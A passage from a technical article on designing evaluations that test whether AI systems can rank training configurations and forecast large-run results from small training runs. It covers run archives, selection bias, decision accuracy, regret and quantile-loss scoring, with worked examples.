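| Gemstones | Width, depth, learning rate | 4.2 × 10^21 | 40 | 1 | Ranking, forecasting | 24,000 |
| Gadre and colleagues | Data, size, tokens | 7.6 × 10^21 | 2,000,000 | 1 | Ranking, forecasting | 13,000 |
| Choshen and colleagues | Nearly everything | 5.5 × 10^23 (K2) | Differs by family | Differs by family | Forecasting within a family | 180 |

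DataDecide's largest run is closer in scale to its smallest, which has only 4 million parameters, than to the frontier. Delphi gets much closer to the frontier, but it has no alternative configurations to compare at 10^23 FLOPs. This trade-off arises because large runs take so much compute. All 75 of DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter runs together took about half the compute of Delphi's largest run.

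In practice an evaluator will need more than one archive. DataDecide is the obvious choice for ranking and Delphi for forecasting, and the evaluator can use PolyPythias to check how much small runs vary by chance.

The training methods in these archives are also getting old. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed test set and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better training methods are probably part of the reason, and the open suites mostly predate them.

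### Runs that never reach an archive

Archives have selection bias because people usually scale up or publish a run only if they already think it is good. Magnusson and colleagues give the example of DCLM, a project that ranked many data recipes in small runs. DCLM released its best dataset and a model trained on it, but it didn't release the models from the comparisons or try several recipes at its largest scale. Magnusson and colleagues say that every AI lab has many small models like these that it hasn't released.

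This bias can make a bad decision look perfect. Suppose a developer tries 20 recipes in small runs and scales up the best two, but the recipe in ninth place would have beaten both at large scale. The archive then has large runs for only those two recipes, so a system that picks the better one gets full marks and zero regret, even though the ninth-place recipe was better. The small-scale ranking also looks more reliable than it is, because lower-ranked recipes that might have overtaken the top two were never scaled up.

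Some of the selection happens when researchers clean their data. Gadre and colleagues searched over 435 small models and kept only those that performed best for their compute. They then removed a group that had done better than the overall trend, because they suspected batch size was responsible, and selected four configurations that followed the trend closely. This is reasonable for a study of scaling laws, but it removes surprising results that would matter in a test of judgment. Without them, any mechanical baseline the AI system is supposed to beat, such as fitting a power law, looks better than it should.

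The choice of checkpoints also matters. McLeish and colleagues estimated the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. One fitting method gave 0.46 when they used all their checkpoints and 0.80 when they used only those after 120 billion tokens. An evaluator who shows a system only part of an archive may therefore lead it to a different answer.

The archives vary least in architecture. Each controlled suite uses a single transformer design or close variants of one, so an evaluator can hardly test whether an AI system can judge if a new architecture will still work at scale. Marin has since begun to add variety. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that the project trained with the same 10^23 FLOPs as the largest Delphi run. The model uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each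 token. Comparing the two runs would be a fair test of architecture only if they had trained on the same data.

An evaluator with some compute can partly correct the bias by training a few of the losing recipes that the archive lacks. At 40% of peak speed, training one more recipe at DataDecide's target scale would take about 500 H100 hours, or several thousand going by DataDecide's own record. A run of 10^23 FLOPs would take about 70,000 hours even at 40% of peak. The evaluator should pick the extra recipes at random, because choosing the most promising ones would bring the bias back.

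### What a lab's private log would add

A frontier lab's records would fill many of these gaps. They should include abandoned runs, real costs and far larger models. They may also show what the staff expected before each run and which configurations they chose, so an evaluator could compare an AI system with experienced people who had the same evidence. The largest runs would still have no alternatives trained at the same scale for comparison. The most useful questions would probably come from mid-sized runs, where a lab can afford to train several candidates before choosing one.

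The lab could run the test internally and publish only the number of decisions, the ratio of large-run to small-run compute, and the scores of the AI system and the mechanical baselines. Labs have recently disclosed more sensitive numbers. OpenAI published the 13 losses that Cotra and Denain analyzed, measured on text from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic responded with its own curve, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) remarks that labs rarely share such data. A decision score would reveal less than either disclosure because it contains no losses.

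Outsiders would have to trust the lab's choice of questions, and the lab could leave out decisions its system got wrong. The lab could reduce this problem by committing to a selection rule before the test, such as including every comparison with at least two configurations that reached the larger scale in a given quarter. An outside evaluator with access to the log could then check that nothing was missing. The comparisons should also be newer than the tested system's training data, because a lab's own models may have learned older results from internal documents.

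## Building a ranking task: which configuration wins at the larger scale

In a ranking task, an AI system judges which of several configurations did best at the target scale. This is the easiest retrospective test to score, but the raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On DataDecide, the suite of 25 data recipes, a rule that picks whichever recipe leads at one small size is right about 80% of the time. The hard part of building the task is determining whether a system beats that rule and whether the recorded winners really were better.

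### From archive to question

1. Fix the target scale and the outcome. With DataDecide, these would be the 1-billion-parameter models and their average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. This has to come first, because another outcome may have another winner.
2. Choose candidates that differ only in what the developer is deciding. Each needs a finished run at the target scale, including the ones that looked bad in small runs.
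3. Decide what evidence to show: which small runs, how much they varied between seeds, and how much to say about each configuration.
4. Ask for a winner with a probability, or for a full ranking with a confidence for each neighboring pair.
5. Score the answers against the recorded outcomes, and score the mechanical baselines on the same evidence.

Asking for a full ranking takes fewer queries than asking about every pair, and it prevents the inconsistency that can arise when a system judges pairs separately and ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. If the evaluator asks about pairs, each pair should appear in both orders, in case the system tends to pick whichever recipe comes first.

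Descriptions of the configurations are worth including. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open models, first from model size and token count alone and then with details of data and architecture added. The details cut the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. Their predictor was tested only within the range of sizes it had seen, so the gain could be smaller for a larger target. An evaluator can ask each question with only the numbers, with only the description, and with both. A system that does well from the description alone is using what it already knows about the recipes, and some of that knowledge could be leakage.

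The complete question below uses recipes and training settings from DataDecide, but its benchmark scores are made up. An evaluator would replace them with recorded scores.

> A developer will train one model with 1.18 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and must choose between two data recipes. With either recipe, the model has 16 layers, a batch size of 704 sequences and a learning rate of 0.0021.
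>
> Both recipes start from Falcon RefinedWeb plus the Common Crawl portion of Dolma 1.7. Recipe A keeps the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rates highest, and Recipe B keeps the top 20% by the same classifier.
>
> The table gives average accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, PIQA, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, OpenBookQA, BoolQ and WinoGrande. Each figure is the mean of three seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.3 points.
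>
> | Parameters | Training tokens | Recipe A | Recipe B |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | 19 million | 1.9 billion | 34.1% | 33.6% |
> | 57 million | 5.7 billion | 37.0% | 36.7% |
> | 152 million | 15 billion | 40.2% | 40.1% |
>
> What is the probability that Recipe A has the higher average accuracy at 1.18 billion parameters, again averaged over three seeds? Give a number from 0 to 100 and explain it briefly.

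Choosing the recipe that scored higher in the largest small run would favor Recipe A. A's lead is shrinking, which points to Recipe B, but the evidence is weak because the lead fell by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.35. An answer near 50% would be sensible unless the system has useful information about filtering, and an answer of 95% would be hard to defend.

The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rewards that kind of caution. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the small-scale leader wins at the larger scale 80% of the time, a rule that always gives it an 80% chance scores 0.16, and a system's probabilities are useful only if they score lower.

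### Decision accuracy and the rule to beat

Magnusson and colleagues define decision accuracy over a set P of pairs as

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

ŷ_A and ŷ_B are the predicted scores of configurations A and B, and y_A and y_B are their recorded scores at the target scale. The bracket equals 1 when the predicted and recorded winners agree and 0 when they don't.

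A small real example comes from *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which searched for fine-tuning data with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and then tried seven of the recipes on a 7-billion-parameter one. These five ranked highest at both sizes:

| Recipe | Score at 1.5 billion | Score at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
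| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |

Five recipes make ten pairs. The small model ranks the recipes 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, which gets three pairs wrong (1 and 2, 3 and 5, 4 and 5), so its decision accuracy is 70%. Some papers report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, instead. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there are no ties, tau equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, so 70% corresponds to a tau of 0.4.

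DataDecide has 300 pairs of training recipes. Ranking the recipes by their results at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicts the winner at the larger scale for about 240 pairs. An AI system could therefore score about 80% by copying the small-scale order, so that score alone would not show that it can judge which recipes to scale up.

The number to report is the system's improvement over the rule of picking the small-scale leader. If the rule is right on 80% of 300 pairs, a system at 85% gets 15 more pairs right, which removes a quarter of the rule's mistakes. It also helps to report how many mistakes the system corrected and how many it introduced, because the same gain could come from correcting 15 and introducing none, or from correcting 45 and introducing 30. In the second case, the system picks against the small-scale leader 75 times and is right in only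 60% of those cases, so a developer would want to know why it disagrees before going against a small run's result on its advice.

Each recipe appears in 24 of the 300 pairs, so if a system overrates one recipe, or one recipe's large runs happened to go badly, many answers will be wrong together. The margin of error should account for this. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points at 80% accuracy, but if the underlying accuracy varied across recipes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the real standard error would be about 4.5 points.

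The usual fix is to resample recipes instead of pairs. The evaluator draws 25 recipes at random with replacement, scores all pairs of different recipes in the draw, and repeats this a few thousand times. The range covering the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. The evaluator should score the system and the baseline on the same draws, because a draw full of hard recipes lowers both scores and only the difference matters. Even this margin is probably too narrow for DataDecide, where most recipes derive from two collections. Resampling whole families of recipes would be stricter.

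### How well cheap rules do on DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues found that decision accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for small runs. A 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the target run's compute. For the same amount of compute, training a small model to completion and training a larger model partway gave similar decision accuracy.

The average combines benchmarks that differ widely in how easy they are to predict. Small runs could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, also took little compute to predict. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a short passage, took much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the target models predicted the winner better than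 guessing. A benchmark is easy to predict when the recipes' scores are far apart, as on ARC Easy, or when repeated runs agree closely, as on MMLU.

Accuracy is also a crude measure for a tiny model, which may assign more probability to the right answers than it used to and still get nearly everything wrong. Magnusson and colleagues ranked recipes by the average probability the small model gives to the correct answer. Using 0.01% of the target compute, they could predict more than 80% of the winners on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks. Accuracy tends to be the better guide once the small run uses more than about a tenth of the target compute, so a question should show both measures.

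Heineman and colleagues made a similar comparison using bits per byte, the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. The table shows how often the configuration that won at 150 million parameters also won at 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
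| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (math) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Some of this gain comes from changing the outcome being predicted. Heineman and colleagues' formula uses the same measure at both sizes, so the right-hand column reports predictions of which large model has the lower bits per byte, and that model may not solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the outcome and found that predictions for two math benchmarks stayed close to chance whatever they measured in the small runs. Those predictions were right more than 80% of the time only when they changed the outcome as well.

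They also tested eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none gave better decisions for the compute than ranking at a single size. Their standard version has two steps. It fits loss as a function of compute C, then accuracy as a function of loss:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This method, fitted to every model size below 1 billion parameters, missed the actual accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. The best variant missed by 2.6 points. Two variants that predicted accuracy directly from scale missed by 17 and 42 points. The worst variant, which included separate effects for model size and training tokens, missed by 65 points. DataDecide gives every model 100 tokens per parameter, so size and tokens always grow together and their effects are hard to separate.

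Fitting a curve to each configuration's results at several model sizes does no better than ranking them at a single size, partly because the fit needs compute for every size and partly because extrapolation magnifies chance variation. If the results at 60 million and 150 million parameters are equally noisy, extending a straight line through them to 1 billion (against the logarithm of compute) gives a prediction with 3.6 times the noise of a single result. Single-size ranking is wrong whenever two configurations' curves cross between the small size and the target. Its 80% accuracy suggests that real crossings are fairly uncommon. The plotted curves do cross often, but Magnusson and colleagues say true crossings are hard to distinguish from noise.

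Newer rules do better. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, had a stronger model write out its reasoning on each benchmark question, then measured how well the small models predicted that text. They gave more weight to words to which the stronger model assigned higher probability. Using models under 100 million parameters, they ranked the 25 recipes with 80.8% decision accuracy on two benchmarks. This took at least 100 times less compute than the best of five older measures.

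In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) got above 85% on the ten-benchmark average with 4-million-parameter models, using about 0.001% of the target compute. Their best measure was how often each word of the written reasoning was among the small model's top five guesses, with common words counting for more. They chose it from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so 85% is probably a little optimistic. Even so, an AI system that scores 84% from the benchmark results of much larger proxy runs has not clearly shown any judgment. The evaluator should include a rule like this among the baselines, fix its details in advance, and give the AI system the same measurements.

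Running all these benchmarks on thousands of checkpoints takes compute too. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability separately. After a one-time calibration, 50 questions per benchmark gave decisions at least as good as those from conventional fits.

### Rank reversals as test questions

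The 60 or so pairs that the single-size rule gets wrong are the rank reversals, where an AI system can show judgment. A reversal happens when the trailing configuration improves more with scale than the leader does, and the difference exceeds the leader's original advantage. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* uses this condition to decide when a small-scale ranking will fail. In the invented choice between filtered educational text and broader web text, the filtered recipe's loss falls by 0.675 nat between 150 million and 9.6 billion parameters, and the broad recipe's falls by 0.735. The 0.060 nat difference exceeds the filtered recipe's 0.040 nat lead at 150 million, so the order flips.

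If the test contains only reversals, a system can get every question right by always betting against the small-scale leader, which takes no more judgment than always backing it. The same strategy would score 20% on the full set of 300 pairs.

A better set has equal numbers of reversals and pairs whose order held, so that always choosing the small-scale leader and always choosing the other configuration both score 50%. The evaluator should also match the two groups by the size of the small-scale lead. Reversals tend to have small leads, so without matching, a system could do well by following a reasonable but mechanical rule of choosing against narrow leaders and for the others.

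A system that knows most small-scale leads hold up will pick the leader on most questions, so it will score poorly on a balanced set, where half the leads reverse. The evaluator should therefore state the proportion of reversals in the question, report accuracy separately for pairs that hold and pairs that reverse, and calculate the overall accuracy at the natural proportions. Suppose a system gets 80% of the held pairs and 60% of the reversals right. It scores 70% on the balanced set, where always picking the small-scale leader or always picking the other configuration would score 50%. In the full set, where four pairs in five hold, the system would score 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, and a developer who always picked the small-scale leader would score 80%. With 80% on held pairs, the system would need more than 80% on reversals to be worth consulting on every decision.

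### The noise ceiling and near-ties

Some recorded winners won by luck. Magnusson and colleagues report standard deviations between seeds of up to about 2 points at the target scale. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two recipes' three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. If one recipe is truly better by 1 point, the archive will record the wrong winner 27% of the time, so even a system that ranked recipes by their true quality would score only 73% on such pairs.

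The evaluator can estimate this ceiling by averaging, over all pairs, the probability that the recorded winner is the true one. This estimate is slightly too high, because luck makes the recorded gaps look bigger than they are. A rough check that tends to err low is to rank the recipes by one of the three large runs and score that ranking against the average of the other two. If a full-size run gets only 90%, a system at 88% has little room to improve.

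Most archives have only one seed, but an evaluator can still estimate the noise between repeated runs from how much a benchmark score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order.

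Heineman and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio for benchmarks. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. The noise is the standard deviation over the final checkpoints, also divided by the mean. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone explained little. An evaluator can calculate the ratio before writing any questions and leave out benchmarks that can't separate the candidates. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when they used 60-million-parameter models to predict an average over 30 benchmarks.

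Near-ties distort the results most among reversals. If 30 of DataDecide's 300 pairs were exact ties, about 15 of them would look like reversals by chance. They would make up a quarter of the 60 reversals, which are the most interesting questions, and no system could learn to predict them. The simplest remedy is to set a threshold in advance, such as two standard errors of the difference, and score pairs below it separately. The evaluator then has to rescore the baselines on the remaining pairs, because removing close pairs makes the test easier for them too. Developers often have to choose between similar recipes, so close pairs should not be dropped entirely. They can stay in a test that scores each mistake by how much performance it loses.

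### Picking a few from many

Decision accuracy weights all mistakes equally. In the fine-tuning example, ranking recipes 1 and 2 in the wrong order loses 0.02 points and ranking 3 and 5 in the wrong order loses 2.54, but each counts as one wrong pair. A developer who can do only one large run cares about the top of the list, so the evaluator should also measure regret.

If the developer can try k configurations at full size, regret is the best score among all candidates minus the best score among the k chosen. The small model's ranking put recipe 2 first, so its regret with k = 1 is 51.92 − 51.90 = 0.02 points. A system that ranks the recipes 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 also gets seven of the ten pairs right, but its regret is 1.59 points, about 80 times as large. With k = 2, both regrets are zero because both rankings have recipe 1 in the top two.

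Regret computed once over a whole archive depends heavily on one or two recipes. The evaluator can get a steadier estimate by drawing many random sets of, say, five recipes, asking the AI system to choose one from each set, and averaging the regret. Because the sets overlap, the margin of error should again come from resampling recipes.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engine research, scores the order of a whole shortlist. It divides each chosen candidate's value by log₂(position + 1), so that earlier positions count more, then adds up the results and divides the sum by what the perfect order would get. If value means the raw 7-billion score, the small model's top three (2, 1, 5) get an NDCG of 0.99, even though they include the worst of the five recipes. Measuring value as points above the worst recipe lowers the NDCG to 0.77. NDCG suits a developer who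 will train several candidates and wants most of them to be good. Regret is easier to interpret when only the best one matters.

### Which outcome to rank by

Validation loss is the least noisy outcome, but the model with the lowest loss may not be the one a developer wants. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports tuning the learning rate and batch size of a 1-billion-parameter model. All the final losses were within 1% of the lowest, yet the settings with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark average. The link between loss and benchmark results is even weaker across very different models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text, and the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with results on six hard reasoning benchmarks.

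The choice is harder when the developer will fine-tune the model afterward. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model with different training objectives and data, fine-tuned each one, and compared all 1,225 pairs. Picking the variant with the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) identified the better fine-tuned model only 33% to 38% of the time, depending on the type of task, which is worse than guessing at random or picking the variant with the higher perplexity.

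The cause is probably the mix of training objectives. Some variants learned to fill in missing passages instead of only predicting the next token, which can hurt ordinary perplexity but help after fine-tuning. The result may not apply to recipes that share an objective, and it isn't evidence about scaling up because all 50 models were the same size. It shows that ranking by pretraining loss can favor the wrong configuration if the developer cares about the fine-tuned model. The best single predictor was how well the variants answered questions about supplied documents after seeing a few worked examples, which was right 70% to 77% of the time. An evaluator whose archive includes fine-tuned results should rank the configurations by those results.

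Researchers also dispute whether the archive's training settings are fair to every recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original won at one learning rate, but the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. Because developers tune the learning rate for the data they have chosen, Wang and colleagues argue that each recipe should be judged by its performance after its own tuning. They criticize DataDecide for using the same settings for every recipe, and they trained their own tuned models to use as targets instead.

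Their remedy for proxy runs is a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal. For a single training step with learning rate η, the change in validation loss is roughly

−η (g_val · g) + ½ η² (gᵀ H g)

where g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures whether the training data push the model in a useful direction. The second depends on how the step size suits the data, and it can flip the ranking at normal learning rates but becomes negligible at tiny ones. Real training takes thousands of steps, and their formal proof covers only a simplified type of network.

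The experiments are more persuasive. Across 23 recipes, the rank correlation between small models and tuned larger ones was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at normal learning rates and above 0.92 when they were trained at low ones. Using the runs at normal rates to pick only one or a few recipes could raise validation loss by more than 0.25.

DataDecide is still usable because its answers are correct about which recipe wins at the given settings, which is why the sample question states the learning rate. They may be wrong for a developer who plans to retune, and nobody knows how many of the 300 winners would change. An evaluator with some spare compute could estimate this by retraining a random sample of pairs at two or three learning rates.

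## Building a forecasting task: what a held-out large run will score

A forecasting task needs only one configuration with a finished large run, whereas a ranking task needs at least two, which hardly any archive has at the largest scales. The evaluator shows the AI system some small runs, hides a much larger one, and asks what loss or benchmark score the hidden run reached. Delphi can therefore be used even though it follows a single recipe. However, a system can forecast one run very accurately without knowing which configuration to train.

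### Writing the question

1. Hide every run above a chosen compute budget. Record the target run's compute as a multiple of the largest run shown, because a 300-fold extrapolation is much harder than a tenfold one.
2. Define the outcome exactly, including the text used to measure the loss and whether the figure comes from one run or an average over seeds. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, warns against comparing the training losses of two Marin models because one of them, Snowball, trained on more code, which lowers the loss by itself.
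3. Describe the target run completely, including the learning-rate schedule and any change of data partway through.
4. Ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 50th is the point forecast, and the other two mark the ends of an 80% interval.
5. If the archive leaves out runs that became unstable, tell the system that the target run finished normally.
6. Give the same evidence to the mechanical baselines, with their details fixed in advance.

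A short question with invented data could read:

> Three training runs of one recipe used 3 × 10^18, 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and reached validation losses of 3.05, 2.80 and 2.60. A fourth run with the same recipe and ratio of tokens to parameters used 9 × 10^22 FLOPs and finished normally. What was its loss on the same validation text? Give your 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

Asking only about runs that "finished normally" leaves the risk of failure out of the test. Dial reports that when the Marin team removed one stabilizing term from the training objective, the loss diverged in models trained on unusually many tokens. A curve fitted to shorter, healthy runs would not predict this. An evaluator with records of failed runs could separately ask for the probability that a run fails.

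### An extrapolation by hand

The usual formula for a question like this is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

C is compute, here measured as a multiple of the smallest run's 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, and E is again the floor. This simpler version of the Chinchilla formula works when model size and training tokens grow together in a fixed way.

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor. The loss in the example falls by 0.25 and then by 0.20, so the factor is 0.8. The remaining drops would be 0.16, 0.128 and so on, adding up to 0.20 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 0.80, so the floor is E = 2.60 − 0.80 = 1.80. A is then 3.05 − 1.80 = 1.25, and a is −log₁₀(0.8), or 0.097.

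The target run used 300 times the compute of the largest run shown, which is 2.48 tenfold steps. The part above the floor shrinks from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.8^2.48 = 0.46, and adding the floor of 1.80 gives a forecast of 2.26.

Now suppose the forecaster's estimate of the floor, E, is slightly wrong. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*), so for any assumed E we can fit a line to the logarithm of L − E and extend it.

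| Assumed E | Fitted a | Largest miss on the three small runs | Forecast at 9 × 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.088 | 0.002 | 2.244 |
| 1.80 | 0.097 | 0 | 2.260 |
| 1.90 | 0.108 | 0.002 | 2.279 |

All three curves pass within 0.002 of every small run, which is far too close for us to choose between them using those runs. The curves' forecasts still differ by up to 0.035.

Chance variation causes larger errors. If the largest small run had come out at 2.61 instead of 2.60, the same calculation would give a floor of 2.01 and a forecast of 2.31. At 2.59, it would give a floor of 1.49 and a forecast of 2.20. An error of 0.4% in one measurement changes the forecast by more than 2%, and the largest variation between seeds that Choshen and colleagues reported was ten times that error.

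This affects the width of the interval as well as the point forecast. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent widens the interval in proportion to the logarithm of the distance extrapolated, and having to estimate the floor, E, widens it further. A system that fits a curve, treats E as known and reports only the remaining statistical error will therefore give intervals that are too narrow.

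The example has three runs and three constants to fit, so no data is left over to check the formula. A real question should show more small runs and several seeds. The system can then fit the curve without the largest small run, forecast that run's result, and use the error to judge how much to trust the longer extrapolation.

### Scoring the answers

The absolute error is the gap between the point forecast and the recorded result, and the relative error is that gap divided by the result. Relative errors make loss forecasts look better than they are, because most of the loss is a floor that no model can get below. In the example, the floor is 1.80 of the predicted 2.26, so an error of 1% in the loss is about 5% of the part that training can change. A power law with no floor, drawn through the last two runs, predicts 2.16, only 4% below the better forecast.

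A fairer measure is the error relative to a simple forecast:

skill = 1 − (system's mean error)/(baseline's mean error)

A system that halves the baseline's error has a skill of 50%, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. The evaluator should average the errors over all the questions before dividing the system's error by the baseline's. If the evaluator calculates the ratio question by question, a single lucky baseline forecast can dominate the result.

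None of this uses the interval. Quantile loss does. For a forecast q of the quantile τ (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9) and a recorded result y, the penalty is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

A result above the 90th percentile costs nine times as much per unit of distance as a result below it, so a forecaster does best by naming the value it really expects the result to exceed one time in ten. Suppose the hidden run reached 2.27 and three systems gave these answers:

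| System | 10th | 50th | 90th | Interval contains 2.27? | Mean quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.45 | Yes | 0.0133 |
| Moderate | 2.24 | 2.26 | 2.29 | Yes | 0.0033 |
| Overconfident | 2.258 | 2.26 | 2.262 | No | 0.0045 |

All three systems have the same absolute error of 0.01. The moderate system has the lowest quantile loss, and the cautious one has the highest because its interval is too wide to be much use for planning.

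Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the result, and for 80% intervals it should be close to 80%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains a network to forecast benchmark accuracy from a partly finished run, reports coverage of 74.6% and 77.6% for its 80% intervals, so the intervals were slightly too narrow. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructed 95% intervals for benchmark scores on public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. Most were also narrow, though not on GPQA and MuSR, two hard reasoning benchmarks. A forecaster can inflate coverage by widening its intervals, so an evaluator should report quantile loss as well.

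Coverage also takes many runs to measure. With 20 independent questions, the standard error on 80% coverage is 9 percentage points, so a system with 70% coverage could easily pass for a well-calibrated one. Asking about ten benchmarks on one large run doesn't give ten independent questions, because a run that goes better than expected tends to beat the forecast on most of them.

### A good forecast can still pick the wrong recipe

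A forecast within 0.2% of a loss near 2.25 is off by at most 0.0045. In the hypothetical choice between filtered educational text and broader web text, the two recipes' losses differed by 0.020 at the target scale, so forecasts accurate to 0.2% would identify the better recipe even if one was too high and the other too low. But two variants of the same filter might reach 2.250 and 2.247, and equally accurate forecasts could easily rank them wrongly. If the error grows to 1%, or 0.0225, the forecasts may not even rank filtered and broad text correctly.

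A large error doesn't affect the decision if both forecasts share it, as in the earlier example of two forecasts that were each 0.075 too high. The decision depends on the error in the difference between the forecasts. An evaluator can measure that only with at least two finished runs at the target scale, a requirement the forecasting task was meant to avoid.

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict the final loss of a training run from its full configuration, including the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of layers. They trained this predictor, called NCPL, on 3,225 finished runs of models below 430 million parameters. They then tested it on runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, which used up to ten times the compute of any run it had learned from.

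The runs came from two open projects. Marin's runs compare optimizers, and StepLaw's vary the learning rate and batch size. The table gives the results for the larger models. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees. The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts all the runs in the right order.

| Method | Mean error, Marin | Rank correlation, Marin | Mean error, StepLaw | Rank correlation, StepLaw |
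|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL | 0.017 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.98 |
| XGBoost | 0.033 | 0.92 | 0.025 | 0.99 |
| Chinchilla law | 0.024 | 0.77 | 0.044 | 0.91 |
| Chinchilla law, one per optimizer | 0.021 | 0.81 | – | – |

On the Marin runs, XGBoost's forecasts were further off than the Chinchilla law's, yet it ranked the runs much better. The Chinchilla law gives every run with the same model size and token count the same forecast, so it can't choose between two optimizers at all. (The correlations are all fairly high partly because the test mixes model sizes, and larger models usually have lower losses.)

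Zhang and colleagues also used NCPL to choose a learning rate and batch size for StepLaw's model with 1.07 billion parameters. The chosen settings gave a loss 0.11% above the best in the sweep. This regret, about 0.003, was much smaller than NCPL's typical forecast error of 0.022 on the larger StepLaw models. A simple power law for the learning rate and batch size did about as well, with a loss 0.15% above the best.

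### The strongest baselines for loss

The most impressive forecast of a single run comes from Delphi. Marin predicted the final loss of its largest model before training it, using runs with 300 times less compute, and came within 0.2%. That is much more accurate than the hand calculation suggests. The fit uses many more than three runs, and the recipe adjusts the learning rate by formula as training gets longer, so the small and large runs are tuned consistently. This is still only one forecast, and some of the accuracy may be luck.

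Marin then tried the same with its 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, for which Liang gave a forecast loss of 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the run came within 1% of that forecast, and the summary published with Liang's post says the run beat it. The final loss was therefore between about 2.230 and 2.252. An evaluator should still count the difference as forecast error, even though a lower loss is good for the model. Dial reports that Snowball, which trained on 10 trillion tokens, also came within 1% of its target.

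An AI system that sees Delphi's small runs and forecasts the large one to within 1% has done worse than a formula. To show judgment, it would have to beat the formula where the formula is weak, such as after a change of optimizer or with data repeated many times. The Chinchilla formula, for example, can't represent overfitting, because its predicted loss for a fixed amount of data always falls as the model grows.

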